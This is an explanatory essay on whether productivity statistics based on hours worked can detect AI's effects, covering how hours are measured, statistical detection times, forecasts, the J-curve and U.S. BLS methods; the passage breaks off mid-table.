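# Can productivity statistics based on hours worked detect the effects of AI?

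## Labour productivity and the hours behind it

Labour productivity is real output divided by the labour used to produce it. "Real" means that statisticians have removed the effect of price changes. National statistical offices publish labour productivity for whole economies and for single industries, usually every quarter or every year, and economists regard its growth as a main source of rising living standards. People also use it to judge whether a new technology has made work more efficient. Since large numbers of workers took up generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images on request) after 2022, economists have been looking for its effects in these figures. Most of the attention goes to output, but labour is harder to count than it looks.

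### Output per hour and output per worker

For a whole economy, output usually means gross domestic product (GDP). For an industry, it means gross value added, which is the value of what the industry produces minus the materials and services it buys. Labour input can be the total number of hours worked or the number of people employed (headcount). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compiles comparable productivity figures for its members. It publishes both versions and prefers the one based on hours (OECD, 2021), because headcount treats a person who works two days a week as equal to one who works five.

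An identity links the two versions. With Y for real output, H for total hours and N for the number of workers,

Y/N = (Y/H) × (H/N)

or, in words, output per worker is output per hour times average hours. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add (exactly in logarithms, very nearly for small percentage changes). So growth in output per worker equals growth in output per hour plus growth in average hours.

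In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers each work 1,600 hours a year and together produce $8 million of real output. Output per hour is $50 and output per worker is $80,000. The next year, each of them works 2% less (1,568 hours), and total output rises 1% to $8.08 million. Output per worker rises 1% to $80,800, while output per hour rises about 3% to $51.53. Both growth rates are correct, and they differ because average hours fell 2%.

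If average hours had not fallen and the 2% drop came from a flaw in the survey, output per worker would still correctly show growth of 1%. Output per hour would show growth of 3% instead of the true 1%, and the difference could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

A broader measure, total factor productivity (also called multifactor productivity), is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Economists calculate it by subtraction, so it also includes errors in measuring output and inputs, as the OECD's *Productivity and economic growth* points out.

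### One week, four different counts

An office worker is contracted for 40 hours a week, eight a day from Monday to Friday, with unpaid lunch breaks. One week she takes Friday as paid leave and works three hours of unpaid overtime on Tuesday evening. There are at least four ways to count her hours for that week.

| Concept | Her hours | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Contractual hours | 40 | What her contract requires |
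| Hours paid | 40 | The day's leave, but not the unpaid evening |
| Usual hours | 40 | Her typical week, ignoring this week's oddities |
| Hours actually worked | 35 | Four days of eight hours, plus the evening |

If she worked those three extra hours every week, her usual hours would be 43, because usual hours include regular overtime, paid or unpaid.

Economists who study productivity need the last row, hours actually worked. The OECD reasons that labour input should include every hour used to produce the output, paid or not, and exclude hours that produced nothing, even if the employer paid for them. The firm's output includes whatever she got done on Tuesday evening, so those hours count, while Friday's hours are left out because they produced nothing. If her work that week was worth $2,800, she produced $80 for each hour actually worked, but $70 for each hour paid.

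The choice between hours worked and hours paid matters more when productivity changes. Suppose an AI tool lets her finish the same work without the overtime. Hours worked fall from 35 to 32, and output per hour worked rises by about 9%, to $87.50. Hours paid are still 40 and output per hour paid is still $70, so payroll data alone would not show the gain.

The International Conference of Labour Statisticians' *Resolution concerning the measurement of working time* (2008) defines hours actually worked as time spent on activities that contribute to the production of goods and services, plus short rests and unavoidable waiting. Coffee breaks count, but meal breaks and commuting do not. The European Commission's *Improving the measurement of employment in national accounts* (2024) lists the rules for European national accounts, which do count any work done on the train while commuting. They also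 count periods at the workplace when no work happens but the contract guarantees pay. Hours actually worked therefore measure time at work and give little information about effort. If an employee finishes early with the help of AI and spends the rest of the afternoon idle at her desk, the statistics still count that time as hours worked.

Total hours worked also don't account for differences in workers' experience. The OECD's *Cross-country comparisons of labour productivity levels* counts an hour of a senior surgeon's time the same as an hour of a trainee's, so a shift towards more experienced staff can raise output per hour even if nobody works better than before.

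### Where statisticians find the hours

Because no country measures hours worked directly, statistical offices estimate them by combining labour force surveys, establishment surveys, and tax and social security records, none of which was designed for this purpose.

A labour force survey asks people in households whether they work, in what jobs, how many hours they usually work and how many they actually worked in a given week. It is the only one of the three sources that regularly reaches the self-employed, unpaid family workers and people in undeclared jobs, and the only one that asks directly for the hours that productivity analysis needs. But people answer from memory, and the European Commission's manual warns that they may give their contractual or habitual hours instead of the hours they worked that week. Samples are small when split by industry, some households refuse to take part,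 and the survey excludes people in barracks or care homes. Cross-border commuters also cause a mismatch, because GDP covers production inside a country's borders while the survey covers people who live there.

*The importance and challenges of measuring work hours*, an IZA World of Labor article by economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, summarises studies that checked the American household survey against time diaries, in which people account for a day activity by activity. On average, survey respondents reported the hours in their main job correctly, but they were less accurate about second jobs. About 5–6% of workers in the survey reported more than one job, against 10–11% in the diaries, and those who did report a second job put it at about 14 hours a week, when the diaries gave about 9. The two errors mostly offset each other, leaving an overstatement of 0.2 to 0.4 hours per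 job per week. This suggests that the total is fairly accurate, but the figures for industries that rely on second jobs may be less so.

An establishment survey asks employers how many jobs are on their payroll and, usually, how many hours they paid for. It counts jobs, so someone with two employers appears twice. A major advantage for measuring productivity is that employers are classified by the same industry categories as the output data, so the hours and output belong to the same firms. However, these surveys often leave out the self-employed and the smallest businesses, and employers have little reason to know about unpaid overtime. Some statistical offices try to correct for the difference between paid and worked hours. Spain has done so since 2016, using information from its labour cost survey.

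Tax and social security records cover almost every declared job in great detail and without sampling error. However, they often arrive two years after the year they describe, and they omit undeclared work. Many also record no hours, or record hours paid rather than hours worked. Finland's statisticians use employers' survey reports of hours where they have them, and otherwise estimate hours from pay. They divide a person's earnings, taken from the tax register, by what the same job would pay full-time, then multiply that fraction by the industry's average working week, taken from the labour force survey.

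The European Commission asked national statisticians in 26 EU countries, Norway and Switzerland to rate these sources. They rated administrative records highest for counting people. For counting hours, they rated business surveys highest, followed by the labour force survey, and considered administrative records only "moderately accurate". Most countries combine several sources, and how they combine them affects the results for industries. Eleven of the 28 multiply the number of persons by average hours per person, which can assign all of a person's hours to the industry of their main job. Eight multiply jobs by average hours per job, which lets them count hours from a second job in the industry where the person worked them.

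### The direct method and the component method

Whatever the sources, statisticians then have to get from a week to a year, and they do it in one of two ways.

The direct method uses surveys that ask people how many hours they worked in a particular week. The sample is spread over all the weeks of the year, and someone who was on holiday for the whole week is recorded as working zero hours. Statisticians average the answers and multiply by 52 to get annual hours per worker, so an average of 31 hours gives 1,612 hours a year. They then multiply by the number of workers to get the national total. Holidays and sickness need no separate adjustment as long as people report them properly, because they already lower the average. Some countries, including Australia and Canada, ask about only one fixed week in each month, so their statisticians must first adjust for holidays that fall in the other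 weeks.

The component method starts from more reliable data that measure the wrong concept, such as contractual, paid or usual hours rather than hours actually worked. Statisticians add overtime, including unpaid overtime, then subtract annual leave, public holidays, sickness and other absences, and finally adjust the coverage to match that of GDP. The European Commission's manual shows how much adjustment is necessary through the Dutch calculation for employees in 2021, which starts from the hours paid in the register of the national employment insurance agency.

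| Step | Million hours |
|---|---|
| Hours paid, including paid overtime | 13,191.3 |
| Correction for employers who report a monthly average | +33.4 |
| Unpaid overtime | +84.3 |
| Annual leave | −1,282.0 |
| Sickness | −512.8 |
| Public holidays | −246.7 |
| Short-time working | −119.1 |
| Parental leave | −87.4 |
| Other absences (short leave, bad weather, strikes and the like) | −79.5 |
| Balancing correction | +30.5 |
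| Hours actually worked | 11,010.9 |

Dutch employees worked roughly a sixth fewer hours than their employers paid for. Short-time working is normally negligible but is on the list because of the pandemic. The published items add up to 1.1 million hours more than the published total, a difference of about 0.01 per cent.

The sources for the rows vary in quality. Unpaid overtime comes from the labour force survey, so this method also relies on people's memories. Annual leave, by far the largest deduction, comes mainly from collective agreements and legislation, and a survey of holidays only helps to spread it over the year. The estimate therefore depends on how much leave people are entitled to, and would be slow to pick up a change in how much they take. The method also has no row for employees on full pay who finish early.

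The direct method is simple and can in principle capture any change in how long people work, provided they notice and report it. The component method is laborious, but it explicitly adjusts for absences that people forget to mention. Ward, Zinni and Marianna (2018) found in *International productivity gaps* that unadjusted self-reports overstate labour input, and urged countries to correct for this. According to The Productivity Institute's *Q2 2026* (2026), Britain's Office for National Statistics is moving from survey-based estimates to a component approach at the end of 2026. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics converts hours paid into hours worked.

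For detecting the effects of AI, the size of an error in measured hours matters less than whether it changes over time. A statistical office that counts 5% too many hours every year will understate the level of productivity by about 5% but get its growth rate right. If the overcount shrinks from 5% to 4.5% in one year, perhaps because the office redesigned a questionnaire, measured hours will grow about half a percentage point too slowly and productivity will appear to grow about half a point too fast.

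### Three questions about AI in the figures

"AI is showing up in the productivity statistics" can mean several things, and it helps to pull them apart.

AI affects measured labour productivity only if it changes recorded output or recorded hours. A solicitor who uses AI to draft contracts faster and takes on more clients adds to output. If he goes home earlier instead, he works fewer hours, which a labour force survey can record if he reports the change, but his payroll hours stay the same. If he stays at his desk without doing more work, neither recorded output nor recorded hours change, even though he drafts faster.

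AI could add a few tenths of a point to productivity growth, and the effect could still be impossible to tell from year-to-year noise. According to the OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026), output per hour in the European Union grew by 0.2% in 2024 and, on early estimates, by 1.4% in 2025. In the United States it grew by 2.2% in 2024 and by an estimated 1.7% in 2025.

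The OECD interprets strong American productivity growth in 2024, and gains in some service industries, as tentative signs consistent with an AI effect. It also names other possible causes, including firms' rapid digitalisation during the pandemic, growing trade in services, and the end of labour hoarding, the practice of keeping more workers than current output needs in expectation of later demand. When firms stop hoarding labour, output per hour rises without any new technology, so the aggregate figure alone cannot show whether AI caused the increase.

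## Which AI effects the measures can register, and how large they must be

Suppose an economy has 100 workers who each work 40 hours a week and produce one unit of output an hour, for a total of 4,000 units a week. If AI cuts the time the work needs by 2%, the same output takes 3,920 hours, which frees 80 hours a week. The effect on measured productivity depends on how people use those hours.

### Five uses for the same saving

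| What happens to the saved time | Output | Hours on record | Output per worker | Output per hour actually worked | Output per hour paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers produce more | 4,082 | 4,000 | +2.0% | +2.0% | +2.0% |
| Firms employ two fewer people | 4,000 | 3,920 | +2.0% | +2.0% | +2.0% |
| Everyone works 48 minutes less a week | 4,000 | 3,920 | 0 | +2.0% | 0 if pay still covers 40 hours, +2.0% if paid hours fall too |
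| On-the-job leisure | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Workers produce more, and also work 2% longer without anyone recording it | 4,163 | 4,000 (truly 4,080) | +4.1% | +4.1% (truly +2.0%) | +4.1% |

When workers use the time to produce more, all three measures rise by about 2% (4,000 / 3,920 = 1.0204). They rise by the same amount when firms cut jobs. This would also happen without AI if firms that had been hoarding labour, with 100 workers where they needed 98, let two go. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Philip Luck, director of the economics programme at the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this is mostly what happened in the United States after 2022.

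Shorter hours do not change output per worker, because the economy still has 100 workers and makes 4,000 units. Output per hour rises only if the data source records the shorter hours. A salaried employee's payroll record would still show 40 hours, and a labour force survey would show the change only if she reported working 39 hours and 12 minutes that week.

Workers who spend the time AI saves them on leisure at work are better off, but the statistics don't record this gain. If managers discover the slack three years later and raise targets, output per hour will jump by 2% in a year when no one's tools changed. An economist comparing the dates of AI adoption and productivity growth would then find no match.

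Unrecorded work causes the opposite error. If the workers make 4,163 units in 4,080 hours, the true gain is 2% an hour, but if the records still show 4,000 hours, the measured gain is twice that. Founders are one likely source of unrecorded hours. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, model the effect of AI on the demand for labour and separate founders' own effort from the hours that firms hire, since nobody pays founders a wage for the months they spend preparing a product. Payroll records omit that time, though a labour force survey may pick up some of it.

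In practice people will do several of these things at once. If the 80 hours split equally between extra output, job cuts, shorter hours and idleness, measured output per hour rises by 1.5% and output per worker by 1.0%, although the true saving is still 2%.

### From saved minutes to points of growth

The size of the signal is roughly a product of three shares:

gain in output per hour ≈ (share of hours worked by people who use AI) × (share of their time that AI saves) × (share of the saving that becomes output or fewer recorded hours)

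Suppose, for illustration, that AI users account for 40% of all hours, AI saves them 5% of their time, and half of the time saved goes into more output or shorter recorded hours. The measured productivity gain is then 0.40 × 0.05 × 0.50, or 1%.

That 1% is a rise in the level of productivity, so its effect on annual growth depends on how fast it arrives. It adds 0.1 percentage points a year if spread over ten years, 0.2 over five years, and 0.5 over two. When adoption and time savings stop rising, the extra growth ends, but productivity stays 1% higher than it would have been.

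To add one percentage point a year to productivity growth for five years, AI has to raise output per hour by about 5%. If AI users work half of all hours, and half of the time they save shows up as higher output per hour, they must save an average of 20% of their working time, or one day in a five-day week.

AI can affect the figures in ways other than saving time. Building a data centre adds to GDP before anyone uses it to work faster, and AI may let firms sell things they could not make before. The formula leaves both out, so it describes only the effect of people using AI at work, and it understates the total if the other effects matter.

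Speed also affects which of the five rows the economy ends up in. In Esposito and Zhang's model, AI makes production cheaper, firms respond by expanding, and total hired hours fall only if expansion takes time. A sudden efficiency gain cuts hired hours by 4.6%. When the same gain is spread over seven years, which is closer to how firms have adopted AI, hours fall by about 0.25% and recover after about seven years. A slow effect therefore must appear mostly in output, since hours barely change. Esposito and Zhang also looked for a link between industries' exposure to language models and their job flows up to early 2026, and found none. They note that their model predicts this result when adoption is slow, but that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls.

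### What forecasters expect AI to add

The lowest prominent estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. According to the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), he argued in 2024 that even optimistic assumptions give very modest effects, on the order of 0.1% a year.

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares the forecasts Congress uses for the federal budget, now assumes something similar. The page published with its February 2026 outlook (CBO 2026) lists faster productivity growth from wider use of generative AI among the forces shaping growth in later years, but gives no figure. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner 2026) reports, from CBO's documents, that CBO assumes AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in the nonfarm business sector over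 the coming decade. That sector is about three quarters of the economy.

Fortune (2026) reported the same forecast as output 1% higher by 2036, and the two versions are consistent. Dynan and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.5 points of total factor productivity growth would raise GDP by about 5% after a decade, because faster growth also leads firms to invest more. A fifth of that extra growth would therefore raise GDP by about 1%.

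A shift of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth is small, but if sustained it changes the cumulative federal deficit by roughly $300 billion over ten years, according to a CBO rule of thumb that Luck quotes.

Dynan and colleagues work through four scenarios in which AI adds more to productivity growth than CBO assumes, by an extra 0.5 points a year in three of them and a full point in the fourth. They offer these as illustrations and decline to attach probabilities. Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told Columbia Gorge News that he would put a bigger boost than 0.1 points in his own forecast, though he doubted that anybody can know. Axios described a Yale team's scenario, based on a survey of what economists and technologists expect from AI, in which productivity grows 2.5% a year for five years, 0.7 points faster than the 1.8% of the last decade.

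Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago, writing for the Economic Innovation Group in August 2026, estimates that earlier general purpose technologies (those used across the whole economy, such as electricity) raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. That is roughly the most economists would consider normal. He notes that some AI boosters claim 5 to 10 points a year, which no whole economy has yet recorded.

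### How long the noise can hide a rise

Productivity growth varies widely from quarter to quarter. Statisticians usually annualise it, which means they report what growth would be if the quarter's rate lasted a year, and this magnifies the swings. Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, report that annualised growth of output per hour in the US nonfarm business sector averaged 2.2% after the Second World War, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 3.9 percentage points. The typical distance was therefore larger than the average growth rate.

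Detecting a rise in growth requires averaging over enough quarters for these jumps to cancel out. The number of quarters needed follows from a standard statistical result.

Let *s* be the standard deviation of quarterly growth and *d* the rise that AI causes, both in annualised points. If the jumps in different quarters are independent of each other, the average of *n* quarters has a standard error of *s*/√*n*. Suppose we know the old growth rate exactly. A two-sided test at the 5% level, which raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed, declares a rise once the average is 1.96 standard errors above the old rate. But if the true rise were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push the average below the line half the time, and we'd miss it. To catch the rise 80% of the time, it must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors. So

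*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × *s*/√*n*

and, solving for *n*,

*n* = 7.85 × *s*²/*d*²

The choice of *s* is a judgement. *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (Kahn and Rich, 2006) reports that annualised growth was above 5% or below zero in 43% of quarters since 1947. If growth followed a bell curve with the postwar standard deviation of 3.9, just over half of all quarters would fall outside the range from zero to 5%. A standard deviation of about 3.2 would give 43%. This suggests that a few extreme quarters account for much of the 3.9, and that 3 is a reasonable, slightly generous value for ordinary times.

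With *s* = 3, a rise of one point takes about 71 quarters (nearly 18 years) to detect, and a rise of two points takes about 18 quarters. Because *d* is squared, halving the effect quadruples the time needed to detect it.

| Extra growth a year | Where the figure comes from | Wait if *s* = 3 | Wait if *s* = 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | Acemoglu; CBO baseline | about 1,800 years | about 3,000 years |
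| 0.5 points | Dynan and colleagues, three scenarios | 71 years | 119 years |
| 0.7 points | Yale scenario | 36 years | 61 years |
| 1 point | Dynan and colleagues, fourth scenario; past technologies, low end | 18 years | 30 years |
| 1.5 points | Past technologies, high end | 8 years | 13 years |
| 2 points | For comparison | 4½ years | 7½ years |
| 5 points | Boosters' claims, low end | 9 months | 15 months |

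The table treats every figure as a rise in output per hour, although the figures from CBO and from Dynan and colleagues are for total factor productivity. For the whole economy, the rises in the two measures are nearly equal, since 5% more GDP after ten years, with hours unchanged, adds about half a percentage point a year to growth in output per hour.

The formula can be rearranged to give the smallest rise that a given number of years of data can reliably reveal. With *s* = 3, that is about 3 points for two years, 1.9 for five and 1.3 for ten. CBO's 0.1-point adjustment is far smaller, so a decade from now the series will still not be enough to confirm or refute it.

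These waits rest on assumptions, and some of them matter a lot.

The worst assumption is probably that we know the old growth rate, when we have to estimate it from the same noisy series. With a 15-year baseline (60 quarters) and *s* = 3, we know the old rate too imprecisely for any amount of later data to detect a one-point rise with 80% power. Detecting a two-point rise takes about 25 quarters, instead of the 18 it would take if we knew the old rate. A longer baseline would reduce the uncertainty about the old rate, but it would mix periods in which growth was quite different.

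Growth might also not have continued at its old rate without AI. Dynan and colleagues mention, but do not model, the possibility that AI could make up for weaker growth from other sources. They cite work by the economist Charles Jones showing that output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years, through one major technology after another. If AI takes over from a fading technology, it could contribute a full percentage point of growth a year without changing the trend.

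The noise in one quarter's growth is not independent of the noise in the next, so detection could take less or more than 18 years. If statisticians overestimate output in one quarter, growth looks too high in that quarter and too low in the next, so the errors partly cancel. If all the noise were of this kind, errors of only about 0.5% in the level of productivity would produce a standard deviation of 3 points in annualised growth, and a one-point rise in growth would stand out after about two years. Business cycles lengthen the wait because productivity tends to fall at the start of a recession and climb for several quarters in a recovery, so neighbouring quarters share their errors. The real noise is a mixture, and 18 years is best read as a rough estimate.

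The test also assumes that we know when the rise began and that it lasts. Someone who tries many starting dates and reports the best one will get a false positive more than one time in twenty. An effect that ends after five years gives us only 20 useful quarters, however long we keep watching. Syverson estimates that growth since mid-2022 has been about 0.7 percentage points above its pace in the 2010s, which is about one standard error (0.75 over 16 quarters with *s* = 3).

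Annual data do not solve the problem. According to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, reprinted from The Economist, US output growth and employment growth have differed by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950. That difference is roughly the growth in output per worker.

### Errors in the hours themselves

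Some of the noise comes from errors in the data on hours worked, and their effect on measured productivity growth depends on whether they stay constant, fluctuate, or accumulate over time.

An error in estimated total hours that is the same percentage every year doesn't affect measured growth. Suppose instead that the estimate has a random error of 1% each year, independent of the errors in other years. Average growth over a period depends only on the first and last years, whose errors combine to √2%, or about 1.4%. Dividing this by the length of the period gives an error in average annual growth of 0.7 percentage points over two years and 0.14 over ten.

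So halving the uncertainty from this kind of error takes only twice as much data, compared with four times as much for the independent noise in the formula.

Measuring over a longer period does not remove an error that grows every year. If a survey misses an additional 0.1% of hours each year, measured productivity grows 0.1 percentage points too fast every year, which is as large as CBO's entire adjustment for AI. For someone who works 40 hours a week, that means the survey misses another 2.4 minutes of weekly work each year. No test on the productivity series alone could distinguish this error from the gain CBO expects from AI.

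Drift of this kind is plausible. Unpaid evening work could grow as people take AI tools home, or second jobs could become more common among people who forget to report them. The drift can also run the other way if workers shorten their days while their employers keep reporting contractual hours. Statistical offices correct some drift when they revise hours against fuller records, but they can't correct for hours those records omit, and payroll records omit unpaid overtime.

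### How long economists took to see the computer

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis write that about 13 years passed before there was a consensus that information technology was contributing a lot to American growth.

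Economists found the effects of computers on productivity around 2000 partly because they had more data, but also because firms had begun to make and use computers much faster in the 1990s and the statistics had improved. In 1996 the Bureau of Economic Analysis began to measure output in a way that allows for buyers switching between goods, which matters when they are switching towards computers. In 1999 it started to count software as investment, and therefore as output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also made more use of equipment prices adjusted for quality. Some of the effects that economists found around 2000 had therefore existed earlier, in output that the statistics did not yet count.

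Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, from an average of 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995 to about 3% from 1996 (Kahn and Rich 2006). Economists argued for years over how to explain this. Robert Gordon attributed about half of the pickup to the business cycle and much of the rest to the technology sector. Nordhaus (2002) describes Gordon's position as a second paradox: after corrections for computers, the business cycle and changes in measurement, there was no rebound outside the computer industry.

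Kahn and Rich asked how early a good method could have shown whether trend productivity growth had changed. They used a regime-switching model, which assumes that trend growth is always in one of two states, high or low, and estimates the probability of each from the data. Economic theory implies that output per hour, pay per hour and consumption per hour of work share a long-run trend, because pay follows productivity and people spend what they earn. Their model therefore uses all three series, which reduces the effect of noise that appears in only one of them.

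A 2003 paper found that productivity data alone could not establish a switch to higher growth, even after allowing for the business cycle. Adding data on pay and consumption made the switch fairly probable, but only once the data ran through the end of 1999. A follow-up article in 2006 repeated the analysis with the figures available each August, before later revisions. The estimated probability of high growth rose distinctly in 1998, and by 1999 it nearly matched the estimates made with hindsight, which date the shift to 1997.

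Two years is much shorter than the formula implies. The model's two states have trend growth of 1.3% and 2.9%, and with *s* = 3 the formula gives about 28 quarters, or seven years, to detect that 1.6-point rise. The model is faster because it uses extra series and allows only two growth rates. It also uses a different standard, since a high probability of one state is not equivalent to passing a 5% test. Kahn and Rich also designed it after the 1990s acceleration, when they already knew there was a shift to find.

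The next shift in growth is a better test of the model. From the middle of 2005 it gave warnings of a return to low growth, largely because real pay seemed to be slowing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then revised pay growth upwards, which removed the warnings, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich reported that growth was still on its high path. But the warnings were correct, since their later estimates, in the Cleveland Fed article, date a slowdown to the start of 2005.

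The 1970s slowdown took even longer to detect. *The Highs and Lows of Productivity Growth* (Foerster, Matthes and Seitelman, 2020) fits a similar model to total factor productivity. Its estimates begin to point to low growth in the late 1960s, but the probability reaches 90% only around 1980. Kahn and Rich describe the widely held view that this delay did the country serious harm, because the Federal Reserve overestimated how fast the economy could grow, kept interest rates too low, and so helped cause double-digit inflation.

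Models of this type are now the main formal tool for asking whether the current pickup is real. In January 2025 the Cleveland Fed article put the probability of a high-growth regime at 41%, due in large part to a revision of the national accounts a few months earlier. The article warns that the model always needs time to accumulate evidence, and that several early signals of change have turned out to be false, mostly around recessions. Using data to the end of 2025, the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) puts the probability at 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on total factor productivity. When its economists reran the model on data ending in 1997, it gave rising but uncertain probabilities for a boom that was already under way. They used today's revised data, so the real uncertainty in 1997 was greater.

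A two-state model could also miss a real effect of AI. If the economy is in the low state, with a trend of 1.3%, and AI adds half a percentage point, growth becomes 1.8%. That is still much closer to the low state than to the high one, at about 3%, so the model would probably keep classifying growth as low.

### The productivity J-curve

AI's effect may appear late in productivity statistics even if it is large and hours are measured perfectly. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper, and Syverson explains it again in his 2026 piece. To get much out of a general purpose technology, firms have to train staff, redesign their processes and reorganise. This work is an investment because its benefits come later, but accountants treat most of it as a running cost. If employees spend a month reorganising the firm around AI, their hours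 count but what they produced does not, whereas an office they built in that month would count as output.

Suppose that people in the economy of 100 workers spend 5% of their hours on such reorganisation. Recorded output falls from 4,000 to 3,800 units while recorded hours stay at 4,000, so measured output per hour drops by 5%. When the reorganisation ends and everyone returns to ordinary production, the new processes make each hour 6% more productive than at the start, and output rises to 4,240. Measured productivity has risen by 11.6% from its low point, but the true gain is the 6% rise from where it began. Plotted over time, measured productivity falls and then rises past its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

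The delay comes from how output is measured, so better data on hours would not remove it. Total factor productivity later has a second error, because the finished reorganisation acts as uncounted capital and the growth it produces is counted as a productivity gain. Output per hour avoids this error because its denominator does not include capital.

Drawing on his earlier work with Brynjolfsson and Rock, Syverson says that the understatement can last well beyond a decade, with cumulative errors of more than 10%. He concludes that even persistently slow measured growth during wide adoption of AI would not show that AI is having no effect.

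The J-curve argument is logically correct, but it explains weak productivity figures less well than it seems to. Unmeasured investment distorts measured growth only when its share of output changes. If workers spend 5% of their hours on reorganisation every year, measured output is 5% too low every year, but its growth rate is right. To hide one point of AI-driven growth each year, the share of hours going into unmeasured investment must rise by about a point each year. After ten years, it would take up nearly a tenth of all working time. Hiding 0.1 points a year would require the share to rise by only a tenth of a point each year, which nobody would notice. The J-curve can therefore easily explain why a small effect is missing from the statistics. The larger the claimed effect, the more reorganisation it requires, and the more evidence of it there should be in training records, consultants'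 bills or the way people spend their day.

According to the Cleveland Fed article, a constant undercount of software and other intangible investment would lower the growth its model estimates but would not necessarily change when the model detects a shift. The model did detect the 1990s acceleration despite the measurement problems of the time. The article adds that if the undercount has grown since 2005, the model may have missed a return to faster growth.

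Luck looks for signs of large AI investment in measured capital. Such investment should come with faster growth in capital, but he finds that growth in capital input has slowed from its 2013–2019 pace. He concedes that badly mismeasured intangible capital could explain this result. The concession is fair, but it makes the J-curve hard to test, because its defenders can always appeal to missing data.

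Measured productivity could be flat because AI has no effect or because we are early in a J-curve, and we can't tell from a flat series which is true. A flat series does count against AI having a large effect with little reorganisation. The J-curve is only an excuse unless its defenders say in advance how long the dip will last and how much unmeasured investment there is.

The same caution applies to strong figures. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, against an average of 1.4% over the past decade, and that the country was moving from the investment phase into a "harvest phase". The Economist's estimate for the same year was about 1.9%. With *s* = 3, growth over a single year (four quarters) has a standard error of 1.5 points, so even the higher figure is less than one standard error above the old average. Brynjolfsson wants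 several more periods of sustained growth before calling it a trend. If growth stayed 1.3 points above its old average, the formula implies that detecting the change would take about 42 quarters, from the start of 2025 to the middle of 2035.

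## United States: how hours are estimated and revised

The U.S. productivity figure reported in the news is output per hour in the nonfarm business sector, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes every quarter. BLS takes output from the national accounts and estimates hours itself from three surveys. *Improving estimates of hours worked for U.S. productivity measurement* (2022), by Lucy Eldridge and four BLS colleagues, describes the procedure, a component method built on hours paid.

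### From jobs to hours worked

The main source of hours data is the Current Employment Statistics survey, which covers about 689,000 workplaces every month. Employers report how many people they had on the payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, and how many hours they paid for. They can take the hours of hourly staff from payroll records, but for salaried staff they are instructed to report the standard working week. An analyst on a 40-hour contract therefore counts as 40 hours, even if she worked 32 or 55 that week.

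BLS then calculates

annual hours worked = jobs × weekly hours paid × paid-leave ratio × off-the-clock ratio × 52

The paid-leave ratio is the share of paid hours that people spend working. BLS calculates it from the National Compensation Survey, which asks employers about pay and benefits. It counts the holidays and annual leave that employees earn in a year, plus the sick leave they take on average, and smooths the result over three years. From 2006 to 2021 the ratio averaged 0.928, so about 7% of paid hours were leave.

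The off-the-clock ratio adds unpaid work to the hours estimate. It divides all hours worked by the hours that were worked and paid, and it averaged 1.043 over the same years. The ratio comes from the Current Population Survey, the American labour force survey of about 60,000 households a month.

For employees in the private nonfarm sector, the calculation for the last quarter of 2019 looks like this (at an annual rate):

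| Step | Billion hours |
|---|---|
| Hours paid | 230.0 |
| Paid leave | −17.2 |
| Off-the-clock work | +8.5 |
| Hours worked | 221.3 |

The self-employed have no employer to report their hours, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses the hours they give in the household survey, without applying either ratio. According to the BLS's *Labor Productivity Hours Data Information*, employees account for almost 90% of all hours, which leaves a little over 10% for the self-employed and unpaid family workers.

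The off-the-clock ratio is the hardest part, because the household survey records how many hours people worked but not how many their employer paid for. BLS therefore assumes that hourly and part-time workers are paid for every hour they work, and that second jobs pay by the hour. For full-time salaried employees, it usually assumes that the employer pays for their usual hours, up to 40 a week. If such an employee worked fewer hours than that in the survey week, BLS treats the difference as time off and estimates the probability that it was paid leave.

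Interviewers ask only a quarter of the sample the question about hourly pay in any month. BLS estimates the answer for everyone else with a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees.

Eldridge and colleagues give a worked example whose result is close to the actual ratio. In it, salaried employees make up 39% of all employees and are paid for 40 hours a week, or 37.1 after subtracting leave. If they work 41 hours on average, 3.9 of those hours are unpaid, and the ratio for the whole workforce is 1.041.

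### An analyst who saves four hours a week

Suppose AI lets a salaried analyst finish the same work in four fewer hours each week, and she goes home earlier. Her true output per hour rises, but whether BLS records the increase depends largely on how many hours a week she worked before.

The table assumes that her whole industry consists of analysts like her, that they answer the household survey accurately, and that BLS treats any time off as paid.

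| Weekly hours, before and after | True change in hours | Employer's report | Off-the-clock ratio | Change BLS records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 → 41 | −8.9% | 40 → 40 | 1.125 → 1.025 | −8.9% |
| 42 → 38 | −9.5% | 40 → 40 | 1.05 → 1.00 | −4.8% |
| 40 → 36 | −10.0% | 40 → 40 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0 |

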